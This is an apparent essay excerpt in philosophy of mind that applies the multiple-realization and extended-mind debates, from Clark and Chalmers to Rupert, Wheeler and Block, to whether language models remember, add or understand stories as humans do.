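The rewired ferrets show how hard it is to meet all four. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of very young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and the animals could still see. Philosophers took this as a striking case of one capacity realized in two ways. But the rewired ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, so their vision differed as well as their brains. Their auditory cortex had also developed some of the anatomy typical of visual cortex, so the mechanisms were more alike than they first appeared. Polger and Shapiro conclude that real multiple realization is fairly rare.

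### Recognising objects with a brain and with a network

Suppose a person and an artificial neural network can both name what is in a photograph. Is this one capacity realized in two ways?

Two systems with different mechanisms must first have the same capacity to count as one kind. A person and an image-classifying network can both recognise a dog from many angles and in different lighting, and a researcher interested only in that ability would class them together. If the researcher's category also covers how they respond to subtly altered images that fool classifiers but not people, it may exclude the network.

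If we grant that the brain and these networks share the capacity, we next need to check whether their mechanisms are of different kinds. They differ chemically, since the brain consists of living cells and the networks run on silicon chips. But the networks' designers took inspiration from the visual part of the brain, which processes an image in stages. In both, the early stages tend to respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to more complex shapes. A scientist who classifies mechanisms by how they process information might put both in one kind. There would then be only one realization, and the sceptic's claim that the mechanisms differ would be false by the relevant standard.

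We have to find differences that bear on recognition. The difference between cells and silicon may not affect the outcome, so long as the same processing takes place. Two other differences are more promising because they concern how a system gets from an image to a name. The later visual areas of the brain send signals back to earlier ones, while many image classifiers pass the image through their layers only once. A network can also rely on faint patterns in the pixels that people do not use.

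The final condition is the hardest to meet. If relying on faint patterns is also why altered images mislead the network, then both its mechanism and its capacity differ from the brain's, as with the ferrets. To meet the condition, a network would have to use different cues or steps from the brain's and still recognise the same objects as people, and fail on the same ones, in images unfamiliar to both. Something inside it would have to compensate for the difference, as the thickness of the aluminium wire does. An ordinary image classifier probably does not meet this condition. A network that did would be a counterexample to the claim that a different mechanism always makes a different kind.

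A network can fail the test without supporting the sceptic. If it fails because its processing is relevantly like the brain's, the person and the network have the same capacity and the same mechanism. If it fails because it recognises objects differently, the sceptic has a good case that the capacities are not quite the same, but the evidence is the pattern of successes and errors. The difference in mechanism helps explain this pattern but would not by itself have shown that the capacities differ.

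### Coarse minds and fine brains

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that multiple realization looks common because philosophers describe minds in less detail than brains. Philosophers count a person and an octopus as having the same mental state if its causes and effects are even loosely similar, but they count the two brains as different because of small details. Bechtel and Mundale think that mental kinds and brain kinds match up if we describe both in the same amount of detail. They add that neuroscientists routinely study vision in monkeys to learn about vision in people, which would make little sense if each species had its own way of seeing.

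The same complaint applies to arguments about AI. An optimist who says that a person and a network both "recognise dogs", then marvels at how different their mechanisms are, has changed the level of detail halfway through. A sceptic makes the same mistake by listing the mechanisms in fine detail and concluding that the capacities have nothing in common, without asking whether the capacities are alike under any description.

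A sceptic who treats every fine difference in mechanism as a difference in kind would also have to divide human cognition into many kinds. Carrie Figdor, replying to Bechtel and Mundale in 2010, pointed to brain-imaging studies in which different areas become active when different people do the same task, or when one person does it twice. Not all of these cases are multiple realization, but some may be. As with the two children who add by different methods, not every such difference can make a new kind.

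McGrath and Russin think that artificial networks expose a further weakness in Bechtel and Mundale's position. One can match mental kinds with brain kinds across species by identifying brain areas partly by what they do. To include a network, one would have to identify the areas *only* by what they do, so that a "prefrontal cortex" would be anything that handles planning and self-control. But a prefrontal cortex defined this way could be made of silicon, so the brain kind itself would be multiply realizable.

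Rosa Cao made a different case against easy multiple realization in 2022. She argued that what a thing has to do limits what it can be made of, although functionalists often talk as if specifying a function left the choice of material open. If a nerve cell only had to send or withhold a signal, many devices could replace it. But cells also do other things, such as responding to chemicals from their surroundings and changing as they are used. The more of these functions neuroscientists discover, the fewer materials could reproduce them all. A chip that did so in real time might have to resemble living tissue quite closely.

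Cao's argument counts against AI only if the extra detail belongs to the function that makes something memory or reasoning, not just to how brains happen to perform that function. The chemistry of a nerve cell could be essential to a mood but irrelevant to working out a proof. The argument therefore seems strongest against the idea that a machine could have a whole human mental life, and weaker against the idea that it could share a particular capacity.

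### Why mechanism still matters

McGrath and Russin accept that multiple realization makes mental kinds irreducible, meaning that we cannot equate them with types of brain state. But they deny that it makes mechanism irrelevant to discovering what those kinds are. Many others who accept multiple realization have inferred that psychologists can ignore the brain. They reason that if the mind is like software, psychologists need not care about the hardware.

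People can play chess with wooden pieces, on a screen or with coconuts in the sand, so a pawn is not any particular sort of physical object. A player who knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from the shape of the pieces. But someone who has to work out the rules by watching could learn a lot from seeing that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which suggests that they move in the same way. Psychologists are in this observer's position, because they have to work out the rules of the mind.

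McGrath and Russin use this against both sides of an old dispute. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were at best a "mere implementation" of the rule-governed processes that psychologists study, and so didn't matter to psychology. McGrath and Russin reply that an implementation can be informative. If a language model turns out to implement grammatical structure, researchers can ask which grammatical operations it uses and whether those had to be built in or could be learned from text, and the answers may change the theory of grammar. On the other side, Bechtel and Mundale inferred from the usefulness of brain research that multiple realization is false. That inference also fails, since watching people play with wooden pieces is a good way to learn the rules of chess even though the game can also be played with coconuts.

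The sceptic can accept Putnam's conclusion and still appeal to mechanism, because a mechanism can be evidence about a capacity even if it doesn't define the capacity. For example, anyone who knows that LOOK-UP, the falling-objects program, works from a table can predict where it will fail before running a test.

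## Parity and complementarity: lessons from the extended mind debate

Since the late 1990s, philosophers have argued over whether the paper people multiply on and the diaries they keep are sometimes part of their thinking. A diary stores information differently from a brain, so philosophers who count it as part of someone's memory must deny that every difference in mechanism matters. Those who don't count it have to explain which differences matter.

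### Otto and Inga

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He finds the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too.

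Most of us would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, available to guide her actions. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, who has the address in his notebook. On their view, information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and the notebook entry plays that role for Otto. They also imagine a twin who is exactly like Otto from the skin inwards but who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there instead. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs, although nothing inside their heads differs.

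Clark and Chalmers support the extended mind thesis with a general rule, now called the parity principle. It holds that when part of the world does a job we would readily call cognitive if it happened inside the head, that part of the world belongs to the cognitive process. Their first illustration is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks into gaps. Turning a block in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time needed to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a block will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the computer does. They expect us to accept the implant's work as cognition, and ask why the button should be any different when only the location has changed.

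Clark and Chalmers consider several ways in which Otto might differ from Inga. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but someone could also tamper with Inga's brain. Inga's memory has a faster link to the rest of her mind, but a person whose link was slowed by an injury would still have beliefs. Otto has to see his entry, but the robot in the film *The Terminator* also sees what it recalls, displayed across its field of view. Clark and Chalmers think none of these differences matters much, but that it does matter that Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can get at the information easily and trusts it automatically. They are less sure of a fourth condition, that Otto consciously accepted the information in the past, because people may pick up beliefs without noticing.

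Clark and Chalmers admit that Otto may not count as having a belief in the ordinary sense of the word. They recommend a wider notion of belief because they think it is closer to a natural kind and explains more. This is a claim about projectibility, so we can test it by asking how much of what is true of Inga's belief is also true of Otto's.

### Two readings of the principle

Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, points out that people have applied the parity principle in two ways. One is to study how the human brain does something, such as remembering, and then check whether the external candidate does it the same way. Notebooks easily fail this test. For example, people recall the start and end of a list better than the middle, but there is no reason to expect this of someone reading the list from a notebook. The test is a reasonable attempt to take psychology seriously,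 but it makes the human brain the standard for every other candidate.

Clark and Chalmers intended a neutral reading of the parity principle. We imagine that the functions the notebook now performs happen inside the head, and ask whether we would then call them cognitive. If so, we should also call them cognitive when they happen outside it. The comparison is between the same functions in two places, so it doesn't matter how a normal human brain works. Clark later described the principle as a "veil of metabolic ignorance", behind which we judge a process without knowing whether biology or something else carries it out.

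The neutral reading is fairer, but it doesn't tell us whether a process would be cognitive if it were inside the head. Akagi (2009) remarks that a stone would not carry out cognitive processes just because it was in someone's head, so it isn't obvious that the Tetris implant does either. Robert Rupert, a critic of Clark and Chalmers, also concludes in *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems* (2010) that the parity principle does not by itself separate cognition from everything else. Wheeler, who defends the extended mind, agrees that we need a scientific theory of cognition that leaves location open and identifies which functional differences matter. Something that could not store information and retrieve it to suit the context would not be memory, wherever it was, but failing to remember the ends of a list better than the middle might not matter. Wheeler says what such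 a theory must do but does not offer one.

Clark suspects that the mind's mechanisms are too varied for any theory to unify, so he would rather rely on our rough sense of what belongs to cognition and what belongs to, say, digestion. Even inside the head, some processes are slow and conscious while others are fast and automatic, and some may use look-up tables while others combine symbols. Wheeler replies that these differences are fairly shallow, since all these processes could be computations over representations. He also doubts that our rough sense is neutral, because most people already assume that thinking happens inside the skin. Our rough sense helps even less with AI. Some people find it obvious that a language model literally answers questions and others find it obvious that it doesn't, so appealing to what we would readily say doesn't settle the dispute.

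### The argument from differences

In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) accept the parity principle, and even call it obvious, but deny that notebooks and other tools meet its condition. They think cognition could in principle extend beyond the body, as digestion does in spiders that inject enzymes into their prey and suck out the result, but that in fact it doesn't.

Adams and Aizawa propose two requirements for a cognitive process. First, it must involve non-derived content, meaning content that doesn't depend on convention. The ink marks "53rd Street" mean what they do because readers of English share certain practices, whereas nobody had to agree on what Inga's brain state would mean. Second, it must have the right sort of causes, because science tries to group things by their underlying processes. Francis Bacon's list of hot things included sunlight, damp hay and vinegar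 that burns the skin, which turned out to have no common cause. Otto has to pick up the notebook, find the page and read it, whereas Inga uses a capacity of the brain that Otto has lost. Adams and Aizawa add that human memory follows regularities that a notebook lacks, and that photo albums, address books and strings tied round fingers have too little in common for there ever to be a science of memory aids.

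This gives the sceptic a reason to think that different mechanisms make different kinds, and Adams and Aizawa apply it to machines. A program that conversed by looking up every reply in an enormous table would not be doing the same kind of thing as a person who converses. Chess computers consider millions or billions of moves, while grandmasters seem to work through very few, and Adams and Aizawa conclude that the two do not form a cognitive kind. They also say that a computer that multiplied by exactly the same steps as a particular person would still lack cognition unless its states had content that was not derived. But here the mechanism is the same, at least at the level of computation, so a sceptic who relies on this requirement is arguing about where meaning comes from and needs a separate argument for it.

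The appeal to causes is also weaker than it looks, because Adams and Aizawa concede that mature sciences have some categories that ignore mechanism. Physicists, for example, classify a pendulum, a radio signal and a pair of orbiting stars as oscillators. So Adams and Aizawa cannot rule out in advance a category of memory that covers both brains and notebooks. They predict that such a category would yield no interesting regularities, but evidence could prove them wrong.

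Part of the evidence that Adams and Aizawa later gave for the bet no longer holds. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they argued that brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while consumer electronics cannot, because the two process information differently. Machines can now do all three. They may still do them differently from brains, but a sceptic can no longer infer this from an inability to do them. Even if no single science ever covers brains, string and photo albums, that tells us little about language models, which perform many more of the tasks that psychologists study.

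Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, objects that the argument from differences, which he associates mainly with Rupert, rests on a misreading of the parity principle's purpose. Critics take the principle to mean that an external process counts as cognitive if it is similar enough to an internal one. But writing a sum down helps because the figures stay on the paper while we work on them, and there would be little point in doing it if paper worked just as memory does. Defenders of the extended mind therefore expect internal and external processes to differ, and listing the differences does not count against their view.

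Rowlands sees that if the outside process is so unlike the inside one, defenders of this reply must explain why it is part of the thinking and not just an aid to it. He therefore offers his own criterion. Among other things, a cognitive process must transform structures that carry information, and must have the function of making available information that was not available before. He also requires that cognition belong to someone, and uses this requirement to exclude the whole telephone directory from Otto's mind.

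The complementarity objection works better for Otto's notebook than it would for a language model working alone. A notebook is supposed to add something to a brain, so it can be as unlike the brain as it needs to be. But the claim that a model's memory is the same kind of thing as human memory is a claim of likeness, so differences between the two are relevant evidence if a good theory of memory would count them.

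### Resources that work differently

Sutton, in *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, calls the arguments from parity the first wave of extended mind theory and builds a second wave on complementarity, the view that outside resources need not copy what the brain does and often matter because they do something different. Sutton uses the psychologist Merlin Donald's terms "engram", for a memory trace in the brain, and "exogram", for an external symbol. Exograms last longer, hold more and are easier to pass around, while engrams may blend and interfere with one another. On one account, which treats the brain as a network of simple connected units, many memories share the same set of connection strengths and each is subtly reshaped as the network keeps working, whereas the entries in Otto's notebook stay separate.

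Sutton takes an example from Evelyn Tribble's work on the theatre of Shakespeare's time. Between 1594 and 1597 the actor Edward Alleyn had to know about 71 roles, more than 50 of them new. Actors did not get the full text of a play. They had scripts with only the barest cues, and the company probably hung up a sheet, called a plot, that listed entrances but not exits. Scholars have found these documents puzzlingly thin. Tribble argues that the actors, the cues, the plot, the layout of the stage and the training of apprentices produced the performance together, so none of them had to contain the whole play. The sheet was nothing like an actor's memory, and it was useful partly because it left so much out.

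Menary (2007), in *Cognitive Integration*, argues that inner and outer processes complement one another, and that when people manipulate symbols on paper, doing so is part of their thinking. In *Attacking The Bounds of Cognition* (2006), Menary had already complained that critics wrongly took this view to depend on a weak parity principle. Sutton treats parity as the special case, because Otto's notebook happens to do what a brain could have done, but most tools don't.

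Adams and Aizawa mock the idea that a notebook thinks by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answering that it was coupled to the mathematician. They call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. Being connected to something does not make a thing part of it, just as the nerve that triggers a muscle is not part of the muscle. Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* that neither a pencil nor a single neuron thinks, but that the right sort of connection makes either one part of a *system* that thinks. Sutton, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *The psychology of memory, extended cognition, and socially distributed remembering*, also deny that artefacts think or remember on their own. They report that Adams and Aizawa accept that brains and tools complement each other, and even find it plausible that the two form extended cognitive systems, but still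 hold that the cognitive *processing* stays in the brain.

In *Explanatory power of extended cognition*, Pöyhönen argues that the parts of one mechanism need not be of the same kind, and that critics who assume otherwise make a grain-size error. A person may find the way using both a brain and a map, and the two may form one mechanism for spatial memory, but this doesn't require a map to be the same kind of thing as a memory trace. A sceptic about AI can therefore accept complementarity completely and still believe that different mechanisms make different kinds of cognition. Pöyhönen also warns against relying too heavily on the Otto example, because it tests our everyday talk about beliefs, while scientists should choose their categories by how much they explain.

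### From notebooks to machines

Clark and Chalmers started with a person who could already think and asked how far that person's mind extended. Whether a language model thinks at all is disputed, so applying their ideas to AI goes beyond anything they argued for.

Applied to AI, parity means neutrality about material and origin. Clark's veil already hides whether a process is biological, and we can extend it to hide whether evolution or engineers produced the process. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that some people add along several parallel pathways, as Claude 3.5 does. We would probably say that these people had an unusual way of adding. If so, we can't deny that the model adds merely because it runs on silicon or because someone built it. If the discovery would instead make us doubt that those people were really adding, we should have the same doubt about the model. Neutrality rules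 out some bad reasons for a verdict, but we still need a theory of what adding is to reach one.

On the complementarity view, credit goes to the partnership. A mathematician and a language model may together prove something that neither could have proved alone, because the mathematician is better at judging which ideas are worth pursuing and the model can try a great many of them. Their success does not show whether the model thinks, any more than Alleyn's performances show whether the sheet on the wall could act. Sutton and colleagues describe an older couple trying to recall a musical they saw on their honeymoon about 40 years before. The wife remembers that John Hanson was in it, which prompts the husband to say "Desert Song", the title she had been looking for. Each of them can remember things without the other, but we know that from the rest of their lives, not from this exchange.

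### A model that reads its own notes

Language models also write notes for themselves. They write out reasoning before answering, and models that work on long tasks can save files and read them back after the earlier work has left the context window. The philosophers in this debate did not discuss such notes, so the verdicts that follow come from applying their criteria.

Adams and Aizawa use the multiplication 347 × 957 to compare mental arithmetic with pencil and paper. A language model might write 347 × 7 = 2,429, 347 × 50 = 17,350 and 347 × 900 = 312,300, then add the three products to get 332,079. If the network had held those products internally, we would count them as part of the calculation. On the neutral reading of parity, they are still part of it when the model writes them down.

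This assumes that the model uses what it wrote, which is not always true. Otto's twin, who walks to a different street because his notebook has a different address in it, suggests a way to check. Someone could change the model's 2,429 to 2,529 and let it continue. If it answers 332,179, it is using the written number. If it still answers 332,079, it may have noticed the error, or it may never have depended on the written number.

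Adams and Aizawa could reply that the digits have only derived content and that reading is a different process from recalling. The objection about content would be the same as for Otto. The contrast between reading and recalling is harder to draw, because the model takes in its own notes the same way it takes in the question, as tokens. There is also no skull to mark the boundary. The notes are outside the model if "the model" means the network's weights, and inside it if it means the whole running program.

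Suppose a model spends several days repairing software. At the end of a session, it saves a file recording which faults it has fixed and which test still fails. The next session begins with the same weights and an empty context window, and the model opens the file and continues. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, this could be a better case than Otto's. If the surrounding software loads the file at the start of every session, the notes are always available, whereas Otto can't read his in the dark. But a model that has to decide whether to look, and often doesn't, is like someone who forgets about their notebook. A model that checks each note against the software before relying on it is treating the file more as a colleague's report than as its own memory.

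Past endorsement, the condition Clark and Chalmers were unsure about, causes the most trouble, because a different model may have written the file or a person may have edited it overnight. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something another person had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open. Rowlands's requirement that cognition belong to someone raises a similar difficulty. Otto is the same man from one day to the next, so we know whose notebook it is. With the model, we first have to decide whether two sessions involve the same subject, and the file may be the main thing that connects them.

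Complementarity fits this case well. Sutton drew on artificial neural networks for his contrast between blended inner traces and separate outer ones, and a language model is such a network. What it learned in training is spread over shared weights, while the file holds distinct sentences that stay the same until someone changes them. In that respect, the model and its file are related much as the brain and the notebook are. Engineers also have a practical reason to pair them, since fixed weights can't store what happened yesterday.

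So the model and the file together form a system that keeps information for days and uses it, and the file's differences from a brain don't count against this. Whether the model *remembers* is a separate question. A simple program that logs the temperature each night and reads the log each morning also keeps information and uses it. If memory is just storing information for later use, that program remembers yesterday's temperature and the model remembers its repairs. If memory must behave in detail like human memory, neither remembers anything, and Otto doesn't believe that the museum is on 53rd Street. Rupert's main objection to the extended mind is that neither the loose description of memory nor the detailed one gives its defenders what they need.

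## How finely function must match

Functionalists must decide how much detail to include when they describe a mental state, and they can go wrong in two directions. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block calls a theory of mind chauvinist if it denies mental states to systems that have them, and liberal if it attributes mental states to systems that lack them. On a toy theory, for example, pain is a state that is caused by skin damage and makes its owner say "Ouch" and enter a second state, which wrinkles the brow. An engineer could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recording of "Ouch" and two internal states connected in this way. The machine would fit the description but feel nothing, so the theory is liberal.

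If a functionalist defines pain by everything scientific psychology has found out about it, the definition excludes a machine with a different mechanism, because those findings are about people. Block imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy each other's novels and films. Psychologists from both planets then discover that Martian and human minds differ as if their designers had made opposite choices. For instance, one stores a lot of information to reduce computation, while the other does the reverse. Block thinks it would be crude human chauvinism to conclude that the Martians don't think or enjoy anything.

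The same problem affects the description of a mind's inputs and outputs. If the description mentions nerve signals, no machine can satisfy it. If it mentions only a pattern of causes and effects, a rich enough person could manipulate Bolivia's economy until its debits and credits matched the pattern of that person's own mental states. Block takes for granted that Bolivia's economy has no mind, and doubts that any description is specific enough to exclude it yet general enough to include every creature with a mind.

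### A conversation from a table

The coarsest standard considers only whether the answers are right, not how the system produces them. Block gives a counterexample in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. The number of conversations that someone could type in an hour is enormous but finite, so a large team could, given enough time, list every such conversation in which one party's remarks make sense throughout. A simple machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. For an hour it gives a sensible reply to anything, yet Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster".

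The team did all the thinking beforehand. Block compares the machine to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves to the other board. The play is brilliant, but the brilliance isn't that person's. But if programmers gave a machine general abilities to learn and solve problems, the intelligence it then showed would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents helped produce it.

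Mechanism seems to matter in this case although the abilities match, at least for an hour. But the case doesn't give the sceptic about AI enough support, because Block claims only that *one* way of producing sensible conversation is unintelligent. That leaves room for many intelligent ways, including the Martians'. Block says only that the machine's processing is not "rich" enough, and that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. A functionalist can also accept that the machine is unintelligent, because it has no inner states that interact as beliefs and desires do. The counterexample therefore refutes the view that the right answers are enough, but leaves open how much inner structure a mind requires. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes even this refutation, arguing that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not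 of its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

Language models cannot work by looking up stored replies, as Block's machine does, except on common questions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^20, or 10^80, sequences of 20 words. Even if only one in a billion billion of these were a message that anybody might send, that would leave 10^62 messages, far more than the few trillion (about 10^12) words in a training text. A model that replies sensibly to messages nobody has sent before must do something other than look up a stored reply.

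### Rupert's dilemma

Rupert (2013), in *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, turns Clark and Chalmers's case for a wider notion of belief into an explicit argument:

1. If the most powerful framework we know for explaining some domain assumes certain kinds of state, we should tentatively accept that those kinds exist.
2. The most powerful framework we know for explaining intelligent behaviour assumes kinds that have a significant number of instances outside the human body.
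3. So we should tentatively accept that human cognition extends outside the body.

Rupert uses memory as a test case to argue that the second premise fails, whether its defenders describe memory finely, in the detail that experiments measure, or coarsely, as a generic kind.

The case against the fine description comes from experiments that Rupert had already discussed in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). In one, people learn the names of married couples. The experimenter then announces that everyone has divorced and remarried, and asks them to learn the new pairs. They learn these more slowly than the original pairs because the old ones interfere, an effect called negative transfer. Someone using a notebook copies out the second list as easily as the first. Another experiment found a generation effect, in which people who made up their own sentence to link "cow"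 with "ball" recalled the pair better than people who read a ready-made one, such as "The cow chased the ball." A notebook entry is just as easy to read whoever thought of the sentence. Rupert concedes that someone might design a notebook system that showed these effects, but they would be optional there, while people relying on their own memory can't avoid them.

Under a coarse description of memory, the notebook counts as memory. Merlin Donald, for example, defines memory as a system of storage and retrieval that lets humans accumulate experience and knowledge. By that definition, someone who lives in a library remembers everything in its books. Rupert asks what this would explain about the person's behaviour. The resident can answer difficult questions, but so can most people with enough time and motivation to look things up. The coarse definition ignores the difference between recalling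 an answer and searching the shelves for it, which affects how fast and how reliably the person answers. Some critics took Rupert to be insisting that an outside memory must match ours in every detail. Rupert replies that they missed half of the argument, in which he allows the looser category and then asks what it is useful for.

### The Martian who remembers differently

In 2009, Mark Sprevak used the Martian to challenge fine-grained functional descriptions of mental states. The Martian may have green slime instead of neurons. Its pains fade at a different rate, and its learning curves and reaction times differ from ours. It seems plain that such a creature could still have pains and memories, which Sprevak calls the Martian intuition. If the intuition is right, functionalists have to describe mental states coarsely enough to include the Martian.

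According to Rupert, Clark has been inclined to conclude that we and the Martian share a single kind, memory, which is coarse enough to have many instances outside the head. Sprevak argues that functionalism then has an absurd consequence. Suppose your computer contains a program that works out dates in the Mayan calendar 5,000 years ahead, and you have never run it. A Martian might have the same unused program in its head, and Sprevak thinks we would count it as part of the Martian's mind. By the parity principle, location makes no difference, so the program on your computer is part of your mind too.

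*In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler 2010) keeps both functionalism and the Martian intuition but denies that everything inside a Martian's head belongs to its mind. We don't count everything inside a human head as part of the mind either. *A Tale of Two Dilemmas* (Wheeler 2015) points out that glial cells hold our neurons in place and supply them with nutrients, which isn't thinking. A program with no connection to the Martian's other cognitive states is no more part of its mind than a copy of that program on your desk is part of yours. This seems a good reply to Sprevak's example, but it needs an account of how much connection is enough.

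We may also be able to accommodate the Martian without describing anything coarsely. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* separates what makes something a psychological state from what makes it a belief. On this view, a functionalist can define human belief partly by its relations to consciousness and deliberate judgement, and still allow that Martians have their own collection of interrelated states. Otto's notebook entries may not relate to his other states as human beliefs do, and they don't relate to any Martian's states either. A sceptic about AI could likewise say that a language model has psychological states, but none of the kinds we have. We would still want to know which findings about our states also hold for the model's.

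Wheeler also has a positive argument for a generic kind, in which psychologists meet a person who shows no generation effect but who stores information and retrieves it when the situation calls for it. They would find this person fascinating and design experiments to explain the difference, but none would say that the person has no memory. So the generation effect can't be part of what memory is. Wheeler adds that the psychologists must be relying on a generic notion of memory when they choose to study this person as a memory case, so the notion has a role in their science.

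Rupert answers that a word can serve that purpose without naming a kind. A historian may need the phrase "Bell Labs research" for all the innovations from one company's laboratories, but the phrase does not imply that the innovations have any deep unity. Rupert also reports attending a 2011 memory conference where, as far as Rupert could tell, none of the hundreds of scientists presented work on memory as such, as opposed to some particular form of it. Rupert likewise grants that we would find it convenient to say that Martians remember, because they behave as we do, but argues that our reaction to an imaginary creature does not add a generic kind to our models of human memory.

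Rupert seems right that we can't infer kinds from the words psychologists use. Wheeler's example still counts against the strictest standard, on which every effect is essential, because a person who lacks one of the usual effects may show all the others. Otto's notebook differs because it lacks nearly all of them.

### Adjusting a model to fit the next case

Block considered a "universal psychology" as a way to avoid both chauvinism and liberalism. Psychologists would start with the creatures that intuitively have minds and look for laws that hold for all or most of them, as geneticists and linguists did in their fields. He thought there was no way to know whether such a science was possible, and expected its categories to depend somewhat on which creatures we happened to meet first.

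Rupert proposes a test for whether different cases belong to the same kind. Scientists usually begin with a simple model of a clear case, then try to cover related cases by adding a term or changing the value of a parameter. If they succeed, the cases belong to one generic kind, but if they have to start again with a different model, the cases belong to different kinds. The models of how the cases produce their behaviour must share many of their parts and the relations between those parts, so similar behaviour alone isn't enough. Physicists can extend their account of hot water to hot iron, but not to vinegar, which Bacon also listed as hot.

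Suppose that the share of a list that people can still recall after a time *t* is *a* × *t*^(−*b*), where *a* reflects how well they learned it and *b* how fast they forget. Rupert reports that such formulas, called power functions, fit much of the data on human forgetting. We can fit the formula to a Martian who forgets faster than we do by increasing *b*, and to one who forgets more slowly while asleep by adding a term. No such change will make it fit Otto, who loses nothing from his notebook until he leaves it on a bus and loses everything at once. But even when the same curve fits both people and a Martian, the processes behind it can differ. If people forget because newer memories interfere with older ones, while the Martian forgets because its storage cells die, models of the two processes may have little in common.

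How strict the test is depends on what counts as an adjustment. Almost any formula will fit almost any data if it has enough extra terms. The test is therefore useful only if it allows few changes and requires the adjusted model to predict results that weren't used to adjust it.

In 2004 Rupert stressed how much human memory systems have in common, including laws of learning and forgetting. By 2013 Rupert was inclined to think that memory is not a kind even within human beings, because the systems that store skills, facts and experiences may differ from one another as much as they differ from systems unrelated to memory. Associations change in strength in all these memory systems, but that also happens in perception. This is a problem for sceptics about AI as well as optimists, because sceptics then have to say which human memory system is the standard.

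Wheeler holds that a coarse category can pass the test, and his example is the physical symbol system. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used this term for a material system that automatically combines and manipulates symbols by rules that depend on the symbols' structure. William Bechtel has argued that people often do logic and mathematics by coupling a pattern-recognising network in the head to symbols outside it. Wheeler counts the network and the symbols together as one physical symbol system. The systems for logic and arithmetic differ in detail, but both contain structured symbols and rules that depend on that structure, so we should be able to adjust a model of one to fit the other. The physical symbol system would then be a coarse kind that explains something and has parts outside the body.

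The example depends on disputed assumptions. Bechtel seems to think that only the network is cognitive, and Wheeler assumes that the models overlap without demonstrating it. Even if the example works, it doesn't show that memory is an explanatory category, which would need separate support. Still, it makes it plausible that a coarse category can explain something. It also fits language models unusually well, since a model that writes out its algebra line by line is a network coupled to structured symbols outside it.

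### Two ways to specify understanding

Rupert's argument is about human cognition, and Rupert advised waiting until we find Martians to consider theirs. Language models are the closest thing to Martians we have found. They do much of what we do but are built very differently, and researchers can experiment on them. The comparison is imperfect because some of their likeness to us may be copied from human text, but we can use them to ask Rupert's question about an actual case.

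Suppose we want to know whether a language model understands a story. Here are two specifications of what that would take:

- Coarse: a system understands a story if it can take in the text and use the information in it to respond appropriately, including to questions it has never met.
- Fine: a system understands a story if it keeps a few cues active in short-term memory, each leading to part of a larger model of the story in long-term memory; uses that larger model to interpret each new sentence; and remembers best the connections it worked out for itself.

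Rupert draws on Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch's theory of how skilled readers get around the limits of short-term memory. The fine specification combines this theory with the generation effect.

On the coarse specification, ordinary readers, Sprevak's Martian, today's strongest language models and, for an hour, Block's table all understand stories. The specification excludes programs that only react to keywords, such as the imitation psychiatrist that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. Block reports that this program answered "My father is afraid of everybody" by asking what else came to mind about the father, and that it rarely fooled people for long if they were trying to test it. But the coarse specification predicts very little. We can expect a system that meets it to go on answering questions about stories, but the specification already requires almost that much. We can't tell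 from it which stories the system will find hard, what mistakes it will make or whether a second reading will help.

The fine specification makes much bolder predictions. Readers who meet it should confuse two similar stories read one after the other, and should remember a character's motive better if they inferred it than if the author stated it. But it excludes the Martian, and Wheeler's person who lacks the generation effect. It probably excludes a language model too, because a model with the whole story in its context window doesn't have to rely on a few cues. If so, language models don't understand stories on this specification, partly because their working space is too large. Few people who doubt that models understand have that reason in mind.

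### A middle grain

We could instead drop the limits on short-term memory but still require a model of the story. A system would then understand a story if it builds a representation of the situation, revises it as the story goes on and uses it to answer questions. Freeborn similarly treats understanding as having an adequate internal model. Block's table fails this condition because it has no representation to revise. To show that a language model meets it, researchers would have to find such a representation inside the network and show that the model's answers depend on it.

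This specification leads to predictions beyond what it states. Suppose a ring is in a box on a ship that sails from Lisbon to Genoa. A reader who misses the sentence about the voyage should wrongly place all three in Lisbon. A system that answers each question from separate associations might place the box in Genoa and the ring in Lisbon. If researchers could change a model's internal record of the ship's location, its answers about the ring should also change.

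Rupert considers describing memory at an intermediate level of detail, using declarative memory (memory for facts and events we can state) as the example, and argues that this doesn't support extended cognition. If differences in declarative memory are to explain differences in people's performance, its description has to be fairly detailed, and notebooks probably won't fit it. If we loosen the description until notebooks qualify, we have to show that the broader category still explains something, which was the difficulty with generic memory. Rupert asks how a kind could play a real explanatory role without corresponding to something like a quantity that appears in a range of successful models, and imagining aliens can't supply such a quantity.

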